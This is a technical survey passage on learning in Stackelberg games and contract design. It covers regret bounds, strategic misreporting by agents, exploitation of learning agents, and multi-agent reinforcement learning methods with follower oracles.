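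A problem can be too large even for a polynomial-time method. For example, Conitzer and Korzhyk's linear program for private recommendations needs a payoff table that is too large to write down for 50 agents. A learner can instead use a neural network with far fewer parameters than the table has entries. Such a network tends to choose similar actions in similar situations, so how well it works depends on whether those situations call for similar actions.

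Practical problems often have regularities of this kind, which the networks in hardness proofs may not have. An exact solver can also use these regularities to discard patterns, so they are a reason to use learning only where a learner can exploit them better than the solver can.

### When the leader can predict the type

In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026) study a regularity that a learner can use to avoid the hard problem. Before each round, the leader sees a context, which is information about the situation, such as data from cameras and motion sensors in a wildlife park. An unknown rule determines the follower's type from the context. The leader knows what each type wants, and she has a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. After each round, she learns the follower's type.

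If the principal can predict the agent's type from the context, she can choose the best strategy against that type by solving one linear program for each of his actions, and no longer needs one strategy that works against all types. She gets from the context the information that the agent would otherwise have to report when choosing from a menu, so he has no chance to lie about it.

Balcan and colleagues prove that this works in polynomial time whenever the rule belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently, such as decision lists, which are sequences of simple tests. A park's list might predict an organised gang if a camera has seen a vehicle, otherwise hunters at the waterhole if it is the dry season, and otherwise a lone trapper. The learner predicts the wrong type a limited number of times and plays optimally from then on.

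But the leader doesn't need to predict the type. In one of their constructions, the context contains a number between 0 and 1, and the type changes at two unknown thresholds, one below 1/2 and one at or above it. An unlucky learner can keep misjudging types near the thresholds forever. But the same strategy is best for the types on either side of each threshold, so the leader can play perfectly without learning anything, just by checking whether the number is below 1/2.

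A mixed strategy can also reduce the leader's loss when she doesn't know the follower's type. Suppose there are three contexts and three types, each context goes with a different type, and the leader gets 1 if she picks the action that matches the type and 0 otherwise. A learner that predicts one type at a time can be wrong twice before only one possibility is left. If the leader instead plays all three actions with equal probability in the first round, she loses 2/3 on average. With two types left she loses 1/2 on average, and with one left she loses nothing, so her total expected loss is 7/6. With ten contexts and types, the learner can be wrong nine times, while the expected loss from mixing is about 7.07.

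Balcan and colleagues define the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension, a measure of difficulty that equals the smallest total loss any deterministic learner can guarantee. The algorithm that achieves this loss keeps every rule that fits the observations so far. In each round it picks the strategy that minimises the worst-case sum of immediate and future loss.

Calculating the future loss can take a long time. The polynomial-time method for decision lists avoids this calculation, but it may lose more utility while it learns. Balcan and colleagues leave open whether a learner can be both fast and optimal in this sense.

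The efficiency comes from the link between context and type. If the context gave no information about the follower's type, the leader would again need a single strategy for all types, and finding it would be as hard as before. If an adversary could choose both the contexts and the types without following a learnable rule, the leader's losses could grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

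## What can a principal learn from repeated offers to an agent?

A principal who doesn't know the agent's payoffs can make an offer, see what happens and adjust the next one. In the online version of her problem she does this for $S$ rounds. In round $s$ she commits to $x^s$ and the agent responds with $a^s$. In a Stackelberg game she usually sees his action, while under a contract she sees only the outcome. Her regret is the expected utility she loses compared with using the best single commitment from the start:

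$$\text{Regret}(S) = \max_{x \in X} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{E}\left[\, U(x, a^*(x)) - U(x^s, a^s) \,\right].$$

In the three-action contract example, a principal who pays 2 for outcome 3 in the first ten rounds and 3 from then on has a total regret of 10 × 0.5 = 5, however many rounds follow. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $S$, her average regret per round goes to zero.

### Mapping the follower's responses

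In the two-by-two game with rows Top and Bottom, the follower plays Right as long as the leader plays Top with probability at most one half. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can find this boundary by first playing Top with probability one half. His response shows her which half of the range contains the boundary, so she tries the midpoint of that half next, and so on. After ten rounds she knows the boundary to within 0.001.

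With more than two actions, the boundaries are flat surfaces in a space of several dimensions. Letchford and colleagues gave a method for finding them in 2009:

1. The leader tries random strategies until she has seen each of the follower's responses at least once.
2. For each response, she keeps an overestimate of the region of strategies that lead to it. At first every overestimate is the whole space.
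3. If two overestimates overlap, she tries a strategy in the overlap. The response must differ from at least one of the two she was considering, so an undiscovered boundary lies between this strategy and an earlier one that led to that response. She finds a point on it by repeated halving.
4. She finds enough nearby points on the same boundary to reconstruct the whole surface, then updates the overestimates.

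Once no overestimates overlap, the leader can solve the usual linear program for each follower response. With $d$ leader actions, $k$ follower actions and $L$-bit numbers, the procedure takes on the order of $Fk \log k + dk^2L$ rounds, where the smallest region occupies a fraction $1/F$ of the space.

The factor $F$ can be very large. With ten leader actions, a region with the same shape as the whole strategy space but a tenth of its width takes up a billionth of the space, so a leader choosing strategies at random would need about a billion rounds to hit it. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) reports that later work showed the leader needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

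Security games are much easier, because the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well the leader guards that target. For $n$ targets, *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* reduced the number of rounds from order $n^{6.5}L$ to $n^3L$. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, reduced it to roughly $n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They use the fact that the leader's best strategy also makes the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. If he attacks a target that she guards with probability 0.3, her best strategy must guard it with probability at least 0.3, since otherwise he could earn more there than now. Each attack therefore gives her a lower bound on how much to guard that target, and the bound stays valid in later rounds.

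### The cost of learning a contract

Contracts are harder to learn. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* bounds the regret when all rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1. With $m$ outcomes, no learner can guarantee regret below order $S^{1-1/(m+2)}$, and one learner achieves order $\sqrt{m}\,S^{1-1/(2m+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For linear contracts, the best achievable regret is of order $S^{2/3}$, regardless of the number of outcomes. The table compares general and linear contracts for $m = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

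| | All contracts, 10 outcomes | Linear contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of $S$, lower bound | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Exponent of $S$, upper bound | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Rounds until the average loss is 0.1 | at least $10^{12}$ | $10^3$ |
| Rounds until the average loss is 0.01 | at least $10^{24}$ | $10^6$ |

Each column measures regret against the best contract of its own kind, so the two benchmarks differ. In the three-action example, a principal who learns the best linear contract earns 3 per round and never reaches the 3.5 that another contract would give her. Earning 3 is still a good result if learning the better contract would take a trillion rounds.

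The difference comes from the shape of the principal's utility. With a linear contract, raising the agent's share by 0.01 never lowers her utility by more than 0.01, so she can restrict herself to a grid of shares with spacing $\varepsilon$ and lose at most $\varepsilon$ per round, or $\varepsilon S$ over $S$ rounds. She loses about another $\sqrt{S/\varepsilon}$ in total while finding the best of the $1/\varepsilon$ shares by trial and error. The two losses are equal when $\varepsilon = S^{-1/3}$, and each is then $S^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, she would try about 100 shares, and each loss would be about 0.01 per round.

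With general contracts, the principal's utility can change abruptly when she raises the wrong payment, so an evenly spaced grid can miss the optimum entirely. She can still adjust the payments safely by giving the agent a small share $\alpha$ of whatever she currently keeps from each outcome. He then switches only to actions that leave her at least as much before this share is deducted, so she loses at most the fraction $\alpha$ of her utility. In the three-action example, with $\alpha = 0.01$, the payments go from 0, 0 and 3 to 0, 0.01 and 3.04, and her utility falls from 3.5 to 3.465.

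But the safe direction depends on the contract the principal starts from, and the number of directions a learner has to cover grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. The proof of the lower bound turns this into a search problem by dividing the space of contracts into small cubes and giving the agent a separate action for each. One action costs the agent slightly less than the pattern requires, which makes its cube slightly better for the principal. With ten outcomes and cubes of width 0.1, she has ten billion cubes to search.

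### Restrictions that make learning faster

That construction needs a number of actions exponential in $m$, so it doesn't apply to an agent with only a few. Dütting and colleagues cite a 2024 algorithm by Francesco Bacchiocchi and colleagues for that case. They also report that learners can avoid needing exponentially many rounds if the outcome probabilities satisfy two conditions. A costlier action must be at least as likely to reach any given level of reward, and effort must have diminishing returns. Diminishing returns here mean that an action whose cost lies between those of two others does at least as well as a mixture of them with the same average cost. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* also gives a method that needs only polynomially many rounds when all agents are identical and returns diminish.

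Better data also helps. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who studies a random sample of agents closely enough to calculate what she would have earned from them under any linear contract. A music platform might do this in a pilot programme before it changes its royalties. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best linear contract with probability $1-\delta$, the principal needs on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ agents, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes.

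For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the term $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000, compared with a million rounds of live offers in the table. A live offer reveals one agent's response to one share, while studying an agent fully reveals his response to every share. However, the constant in Høgsgaard's proof is large, and Høgsgaard did not try to reduce it. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the resulting bound is about three million agents.

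### Agents who answer falsely

All of these methods assume that the agent gives his true best response in every round. That is reasonable if each round brings a new agent, but an agent who stays for many rounds has a reason to lie. In the two-by-two game, suppose that the follower plays Left whenever the leader's probability of Top is above zero. Her search then leads her to play Bottom almost always, so he earns about 1 per round instead of 1/2, and she earns about 3 instead of 3.5. He earns only about 1 in total during her ten trial rounds, instead of 5.5, but he recovers that loss in the next nine rounds.

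*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of deception in security games. In its example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gets 3 for a successful attack on A, 1 for a successful attack on B, and nothing for attacking a guarded target.

| | Attacker is truthful | Attacker pretends A is worth 1 to him |
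|---|---|---|
| Probability of guarding A | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of guarding B | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Attacker's true utility from attacking A | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Defender's utility | −1/4 | −1/2 |

Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to her maximin strategy, which is her best strategy against an attacker who wants to hurt her as much as possible. She could have computed that strategy without learning anything about him. The proof leaves out any losses he takes by lying while she is learning, and assumes that he keeps acting on the lie afterwards.

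As a remedy, Gan and colleagues let the defender commit in advance to a policy for using whatever she learns. Suppose she announces that she will always guard B with a probability 0.01 lower than the one that seems optimal. An attacker who claims to value the targets equally must then attack B to act consistently with his claim, and he gets only about 1/2. But this policy would hurt the defender against a truthful attacker, who would also switch to B, where she now loses 0.76 on average. She has to weigh such effects across all the types the attacker might claim to be. Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy that does this best by a worst-case measure.

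Haghtalab and colleagues instead have the principal react slowly. Suppose the agent discounts utility by a factor of $\gamma$ each round, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the principal waits $D$ rounds before using each response, the agent can gain at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ from a lie. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a delay of 53 rounds, this is less than 0.04. In the two-by-two game, the agent loses more utility by lying when the principal's strategy is further from his true boundary, so with this delay he could shift the boundary she learns by only about 0.02.

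The learner must still tolerate small lies, and it must do something useful during the delay. If it runs 53 copies of an algorithm in turn, its regret can be 53 times as high. Haghtalab and colleagues get lower regret by making varied offers in batches. In security games, their regret is of order $n(\log S + 1/(1-\gamma))$, up to logarithmic factors, so the agent's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. The method works because the principal is more patient than the agent, but the necessary delay grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

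### When both sides are equally patient

Suppose a seller faces the same buyer in every round, the two are equally patient, and the buyer's value for the item never changes. Then no policy of adjusting the price earns the seller more than the best fixed price. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from this known result, which it calls the No Learning Theorem.

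Suppose the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The best fixed price is 96, which earns the seller 32 per round on average. If she tried to earn more by lowering the price to 35 after a refusal, a buyer who values the item at 96 would refuse to pay 96 and wait for the lower price, because he gains nothing by paying his full value.

Learning becomes worthwhile if the seller can only charge 22, 40 or 61, or choose among these at random. Her best fixed policy then has an average price of 35 and earns about 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, she can instead charge 61 first and lower the average price to 35 only if the buyer refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 35 per round, or 70 in total, if he accepts 61 both times, but only 61 in total if he refuses first. He therefore accepts, and she earns about 26.2 per round. This is still less than she would earn if she could charge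 96.

Albert and colleagues argue that learning usually helps the leader in Stackelberg games and that pricing is the exception. They prove that learning helps, given enough rounds, if some group of follower types responds to the best fixed strategy with actions that no other type would choose. The leader plays that strategy in every round but the last, when she uses what she has learned. Other types don't imitate the group, because they would lose more over the many earlier rounds than they could gain in the last one. In random games with five actions for each player, this condition held in 40 of 100 games with two follower types and 71 of 100 with five types. With 15 follower actions, it held in 73 and 98. Learning can also help when the condition fails, as in the example with three prices.

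These figures measure how often learning helps, not how much. In the policy used for the proof, the leader gains only in the last round, so her average gain per round shrinks as the game gets longer. The experiments show larger gains but don't separate the effect of learning from that of long-term commitment. In a version of the game of chicken, for example, the leader's average utility per round rises from 1/6 in a one-round game to 1/2 in a two-round game. She can get this without learning anything about the follower, by promising to give way in the second round if he gives way in the first.

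### Agents who are learning too

An agent may also be unable to work out his best response, let alone a clever lie, because he doesn't know the principal's strategy or the results of his own actions. He can then learn from experience as well. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, compare what the principal can earn from such an agent with $U^*$, her utility in a Stackelberg equilibrium. Their results depend on how he learns:

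- A no-regret agent does almost as well, on average, as he would have done with the best single action in every round.
- A no-swap-regret agent meets a stricter test. For each action he has used, he would have gained almost nothing on average by replacing it with some other action in all the rounds where he used it.
- A mean-based agent almost never takes an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of another. Many common no-regret algorithms work this way.

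Against a no-regret agent whose regret after $S$ rounds is $\text{Reg}(S)$, the principal can guarantee an average payoff of at least $U^*$ minus a term of order $\sqrt{\text{Reg}(S)/S}$. She can do this by repeating one well-chosen strategy, and the agent doesn't need to believe any announcement. Against a no-swap-regret agent with swap regret $\text{SReg}(S)$, she can't average more than $U^*$ plus a term of order $\text{SReg}(S)/S$, even if she knows his algorithm and keeps changing her strategy. If both kinds of regret are about $\sqrt{S}$, then after a million rounds the lower bound is about 0.03 below $U^*$ and the upper bound about 0.001 above it, ignoring constants.

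The first term is larger because an agent with a small average loss can still make rare mistakes that harm the principal. If he loses 0.01 per round on average, he may be taking an action that is 0.1 worse for him in a tenth of the rounds. In each of those rounds, the principal could lose much more than 0.1.

Lin and Chen's third result is that the principal can sometimes earn much more than $U^*$ from a mean-based agent. They prove this for a game in which the principal influences the agent through information, but the three-action contract example shows how such exploitation works. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest total expected payoff so far, and the principal pays 3 for outcome 3 in the first 200 rounds and then stops paying.

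| Rounds | Payment for outcome 3 | Agent's action | Agent's utility per round | Principal's utility per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 201 to 300 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 |

After round 200, action 2 still has a good record from the earlier rounds, so the agent keeps working without pay until new losses cancel out that record. The principal earns about 3.67 per round, more than the 3.5 she gets from the best fixed contract. The agent ends with a total of 0, and no single action would have given him more over the 300 rounds, so he has no regret. But he would have gained 100 by doing nothing whenever he took action 2. An agent with low swap regret would have stopped working much sooner.

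Low swap regret protects the agent only if he has no private information. Lin and Chen cite earlier work in which a principal exploits a no-swap-regret agent who has a hidden type.

### Paying agents to reveal what they want

A learning agent's preferences are harder to discover because his behaviour depends on everything that has happened so far. If his past choices have earned him much more than any fixed action would have, he can act almost arbitrarily for many rounds and still have no regret. A principal who raises a payment until the agent switches actions could therefore misjudge how much the switch requires. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for a principal who can see the agents' actions and pay for them directly.

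With one agent, the principal starts by offering a payment of 1 for each action. After each round, she lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the others, keeping the total constant. If he prefers one action, he keeps choosing it until the lower payment cancels its advantage. In the long run, the average payments exactly offset his preferences. For instance, if two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.2 to him, the average payments approach 0.7 and 1.3, and she learns from the difference that he values the first action 0.6 more than the second.

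This works with any no-regret algorithm, and the principal doesn't need to know which one the agent uses. To learn his preferences to within $\varepsilon$, she needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in the number of actions. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a leader who can only vary her own strategy. Without further assumptions or details of the follower's algorithm, such a leader can't learn his payoffs at all.

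With several agents, the principal studies one at a time. She privately tells the others which actions to take and pays each of them 2 for obeying, which is always enough because their payoffs lie between 0 and 1. She repeats this for every combination of the others' actions, so the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

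Once she knows the agents' preferences, she can compute the best mixture of recommendations and payments and steer them towards it. Her average utility then approaches the most that any principal can guarantee against no-regret agents. The gap shrinks in proportion to $S^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. This guarantee could still fail if an agent is far-sighted. If he expects his answers to determine his later pay, he may accept regret while she is learning in order to appear harder to please.

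## How does multi-agent reinforcement learning search for a leader's strategy?

A leader who acts over many steps commits to a policy, and she usually has far too many policies to test on a real follower. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) moves the search into a simulator, where learning agents play both roles for thousands or millions of rounds. To choose well, the leader has to find out how the follower would respond to policies she isn't currently using. MARL methods differ mainly in how they give her this information.

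### Why training side by side misses the commitment

The simplest approach is to let both players learn at the same time with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two-by-two game with rows Top and Bottom, suppose the leader plays Top with probability $p$ and the follower plays Left with probability $\ell$. The leader's expected utility is $3 + p - 2\ell$. If she treats the follower as part of her environment, she takes $\ell$ as given, so raising $p$ always increases her utility. She therefore learns to play Top, he learns to play Left, and she gets a utility of 2.

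She could get 3.5 by committing to $p = 1/2$, because $\ell$ depends on $p$. But to discover this, she would have to keep $p$ at $1/2$ until he adapted, then compare the result with what other values of $p$ would have brought.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a survey of the links between games and MDPs, notes that a learner faces an MDP only while the other players' policies stay fixed. If the other players are learning too, the learner's environment keeps changing, and play may never settle. In one example, the leader picks a number $x$ and the follower picks a number $y$, with utilities $xy$ and $-xy$. Each repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises their own utility. They start 0.71 from the equilibrium at $x = y = 0$ and spiral outwards, reaching a distance of 0.91 after fifty steps.

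### An oracle for the follower's response

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, split the problem in two. An oracle takes the leader's policy and returns the follower's response to it, and the leader trains against the oracle. The oracle can be a solver, a learning algorithm or anything else that produces the response. The leader's optimal policy in this training problem is part of a Stackelberg equilibrium if two conditions hold:

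1. For every policy she tries, the oracle computes the follower's best response to that policy.
2. Her reward for the policy is what she earns against that response, not what she earns while the follower is still adapting.

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2022; extended October 2026) tested the second condition on a game in which both players want to pick the same action. If both pick A, the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 0.001. If both pick B, the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 2. The follower gains so little from A that he is slow to learn to play it. When the leader's reward included only play after he had learned, she ended up with 2 in all 25 runs. When it also included play during his learning period, she ended up with 2 in only 5 runs and with 1 in the others.

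A leader who uses reinforcement learning needs a third condition, because such methods give credit to single actions instead of comparing whole policies. The condition is that the oracle may only query what she would do in a given situation, not read the weights of her neural network. Each query then becomes a step in her training episode. She first answers the queries without reward, and then plays the game against the response the oracle computes from her answers.

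Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that this turns the leader's problem into a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker sees only part of the state. Here, the hidden part includes the follower's response. The leader can then use any reinforcement learning method for a single decision-maker, though it isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policy. If the best commitment is NP-hard to find and the oracle is fast, the best policy in the POMDP is also NP-hard to find.

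### How learning against a perfect follower can fail

Gerstgrasser and Parkes use a repeated game to show that leaving out the queries and letting the follower respond perfectly from the leader's first move can fail. The game has the following payoffs, with the leader's utility listed first.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

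Each player remembers only the other's last action. The leader's best policy is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the follower's last action. If the game is long enough, the follower responds by always cooperating, and the leader gets 0 in every round. The table shows what the leader experiences under each rule she could follow after the first round.

| Her reply to cooperation | Her reply to defection | Follower's best response | What she observes after he defects |
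|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Always defect | Cooperating brings −2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Always cooperate | Nothing, because he never defects |
| Defect | Cooperate | Always defect | Cooperating brings −2 |
| Defect | Defect | Always defect | Defecting brings −3 |

Tit for tat works because the leader would answer a defection by defecting, but while she plays it, the follower never defects, so she cannot learn this from experience. When he does defect, cooperating earns her more than defecting. Both Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely when higher rewards follow them, therefore teach her to forgive. He then defects in every round and she gets −2.

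Queries solve the problem. The oracle queries what the leader would do after a defection, she answers "defect", and a whole game of cooperation follows. The learning algorithm therefore credits that answer for the high reward. Even without queries, evolutionary strategies, which compare the total rewards of whole policies, also succeeded in this game.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues give a smaller example whose gradient can be computed by hand. The leader plays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The follower queries her once and plays whatever she answers. If she then plays $a$ and he plays $b$, she gets $2b - a$, which averages $2p - p = p$, so she should raise $p$ to 1. If the algorithm credits only her action in the game, the average gradient is −1, because playing 1 lowers her payoff by 1. Her answer to the query contributes +2, so the correct gradient is +1. After 1,000 updates from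 $p = 1/2$, the average $p$ was 0.989 with credit for the query and 0.011 without it.

### A follower trained in advance

Training a new follower for every policy the leader tries is slow. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead train one follower in advance against many randomly chosen leader policies. The follower receives the leader's answers to a fixed list of queries along with its usual observations, so it can learn to respond to each kind of leader. They then freeze the follower's policy and train the leader against it, starting every episode with the same queries.

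They tested this on 12 two-action games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt, each repeated for ten rounds. The players remembered only the previous round, so the leader's policy could be fully described with five queries, one for the first round and one for each of the four combinations of previous actions. The leader reached or came very close to the theoretical optimum in every game.

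| Method | Simulated steps |
|---|---|
| Follower trained in advance | about 50,000, including his own training |
| Follower who learns afresh by Q-learning for each leader policy | 500,000 at best; most games unfinished after 2 million |
| Evolutionary search, from a 2022 paper by Jan Balaguer and colleagues | 1.28 billion |

The last figure is the total length of training, but the search may have found good policies much earlier. To check that the follower was best-responding, Gerstgrasser and Parkes also trained it further against the finished leader and found no improvement.

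A harder test used the video game *Space Invaders*. Two players, a seller and a buyer, shoot aliens in separate copies of the game. The seller receives five bullets during an episode and can fire each one or sell it to the buyer. A hit is worth 1 to the buyer but only 0.1 to the seller. In the 2026 version, the follower first learned how to respond to any five prices, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained 25 leaders in each role.

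| | Seller leads | Buyer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a bullet | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Seller's payoff | 3.28 | 1.17 |
| Buyer's payoff | 1.02 | 2.43 |

Leading was worth more than 1.4 units to either player. Training had four stages of about two million steps each, and the first three can be reused for other leaders. Five queries were enough here because the leader's shooting doesn't affect the follower, who only needs to know the prices. If the leader's policy affected the follower in thousands of situations, a short list of queries could miss important ones.

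### The Stackelberg POMDP

Gianluca Brero and colleagues developed an earlier version of the POMDP construction, the Stackelberg POMDP, for followers who adapt through a learning algorithm. Each of the leader's training episodes contains the follower's entire learning process, followed by one play of the game. The 2026 version covers any response procedure that works through queries, whether or not it reaches an equilibrium. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the POMDP is the leader's best commitment against that procedure.

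For this to hold, the leader's action may depend only on what she observes in the game, so that she can't tell a query from real play. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed what happens otherwise in a five-round prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and defecting against a cooperator gives 0. A leader who knew when she was being queried promised to reciprocate cooperation, then defected in every round of real play and earned 0 per round. Leaders without this information earned −0.8 per round, which a leader can get without breaking a promise by defecting once at the start and then playing tit for tat. The score of 0 isn't the value of any commitment, because the leader got it by breaking her promise.

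The training software can use information about the follower's learning that the leader's policy must not use. Gerstgrasser and colleagues train the leader with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps, with a critic that estimates future rewards. The critic receives the full state of the simulation, including how far the follower's learning has progressed. They discard the critic after training.

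### Following the gradient through the response

If both players' utilities are smooth, the leader can calculate how the follower's response will change instead of observing it. Let her choose $x$ and let $y^*(x)$ be his best response. The slope of her utility is then

$$\frac{dU}{dx} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial x} + \frac{dy^*}{dx}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial y}, \qquad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial y\,\partial x}.$$

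The second formula holds because the slope of his utility $V$ in $y$ stays at zero as his best response moves. In a two-timescale method, she takes small steps along $dU/dx$ while he takes larger steps along $\partial V/\partial y$, so that $y$ stays close to $y^*(x)$.

Stackelberg's two firms show what the extra term does. The leader's profit is $U = x(4000-x-y)$ and the follower's is $V = y(4000-x-y)$, so $dy^*/dx = -1/2$ and the extra term is $x/2$. Once the follower has learned his best response, the leader's slope is $2000 - x$, so she settles at the Stackelberg output of 2,000. Without the extra term, the slope is $2000 - \tfrac32 x$, so she settles at about 1,333, the output when both firms choose at the same time. Making the follower learn faster doesn't correct this, because the leader would still ignore how he responds to her.

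Learning with opponent-learning awareness needs less computation because it predicts only the follower's next step. With a follower step size of 0.1, the extra term in the example of the firms is $0.1x$ instead of $x/2$. The leader settles at an output of about 1,429 and a profit of 1.84 million, which is between the 1.78 million it earns when the firms move simultaneously and the 2 million it earns in the Stackelberg equilibrium. In Garrido-Merchán's example with $xy$ and $-xy$, the same correction turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and the distance from equilibrium falls from 0.71 to 0.50 in fifty steps.

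These methods need the second derivatives of the follower's utility, or estimates of them from simulated play. If the follower's policy is a neural network, $\partial^2 V/\partial y^2$ is a matrix with one row for every weight, so inverting it exactly is usually impractical. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Vinzenz Thoma and colleagues that such a method reaches a stationary point, where the slope of the leader's utility is zero. The proof assumes a smooth problem and a follower whose choices are partly random.

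The randomness matters because a follower who picks from a list of actions doesn't respond smoothly. In the two-by-two game, he switches from Right to Left when $p$ passes one half, and the slope of his response is zero everywhere else. Suppose instead that he plays Left with probability $1/(1+e^{-(2p-1)/\tau})$, where a larger $\tau$ means more randomness.

| | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
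| Leader's best $p$ | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Her utility there | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| She ends at $p = 1$ and a utility of 2 if she starts above | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Less randomness brings the best stationary point closer to the true optimum of 3.5, but the leader reaches it from fewer starting points. A guarantee that she will reach some stationary point still holds if she reaches a worse one.

### Stackelberg Q-learning

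Q-learning can also be adapted to a leader and a follower. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study a version in which, in each state, the leader picks an action $a$ and the follower sees it before picking $b$. Each player has a table $Q^i(s,a,b)$ of estimated long-run rewards. In round $k$, the follower's reply $b_k(s,a)$ is the action that maximises $Q^2_k(s,a,b)$, and the leader's action $a_k(s)$ maximises $Q^1_k(s,a,b_k(s,a))$. The tables then change to

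$$Q^1_{k+1}(s,a,b) = r^1(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a,b)\, \max_{a'} Q^1_k\big(s',a',b_k(s',a')\big),$$

$$Q^2_{k+1}(s,a,b) = r^2(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a,b)\, \max_{b'} Q^2_k\big(s',a_k(s'),b'\big),$$

where $r^i$ are the rewards, $P$ the probabilities of the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

The leader commits to only one action at a time here, so she can't threaten to punish the follower later. In the hops example, the brewer would therefore never order.

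The updates can also go round in circles. Suppose two workshops share a machine and $\gamma = 0.75$.

| Who has the machine | What they do | Leader's reward | Follower's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Keeps it | 1 | 0 |
| Leader | Passes it on | 0 | 3 |
| Follower | Keeps it | 3 | 1 |
| Follower | Passes it back | 0 | 0 |

If the leader always passes the machine on, the follower will pass it back, so she would rather keep it. But if she always keeps it, he will keep it too, and she would rather pass it on. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the updates can't converge. Starting from tables of zeros, the players' choices eventually repeat every five rounds.

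A leader who could commit to a mixed strategy would avoid the cycle. If she promised to pass the machine on with probability 2/3 each time she had it, the follower would be willing to keep it. She would get about 8.4 in total if she started with the machine, compared with 4 if she always kept it.

Jeong and Lee prove a bound on the error for games in which a stable pair of choices exists. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the leader's table after $k$ rounds differs from the equilibrium table $Q^1_*$ by at most

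$$\frac{6}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k + \frac{3\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each round, but the second stays. Roughly, $\varepsilon$ is small if each player's choice is about the worst one for the other player, as in a game of pure conflict. Some $\varepsilon$ always satisfies the assumption, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful.

In their test game, which has one state and $\gamma = 0.8$, the assumption requires $\varepsilon$ to be at least 0.5 even at equilibrium. The second term is then 7.5, while the leader's equilibrium values lie between 2.2 and 2.9. The actual error stayed below the bound and shrank geometrically, as the first term does. The analysis also assumes that the players know all rewards and probabilities, and Jeong and Lee leave learning from samples to future work.

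### Several followers

With several followers, the oracle must return an equilibrium among them. Even in a one-round game with known payoffs, the leader's problem is NP-hard if the followers play the equilibrium she prefers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that it is also NP-hard with just two followers if they play the pure equilibrium that is worst for her. In games with many steps, a stable pair of fixed choices may not exist. If the two workshops were both followers, the oracle would face the same cycle. Garrido-Merchán also points to proofs that no learning rule can always lead to a Nash equilibrium if each player ignores the others' payoffs.

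Practical methods therefore use whatever responses the followers' learning algorithms produce. In one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests, a seller has one item, and two buyers each know privately what it is worth to them. Each buyer sends one of two messages, and the seller then decides which buyer to approach first and at what price. She wants the item to go to the buyer who values it most.

The buyers use a no-regret algorithm to learn which messages to send. The oracle stops once no buyer could gain more than 0.05 on average by always sending the same message. In the simplest version, the item's average value to its recipient was 0.44, the highest possible, in all 25 runs, compared with 0.38 for the best method without messages.

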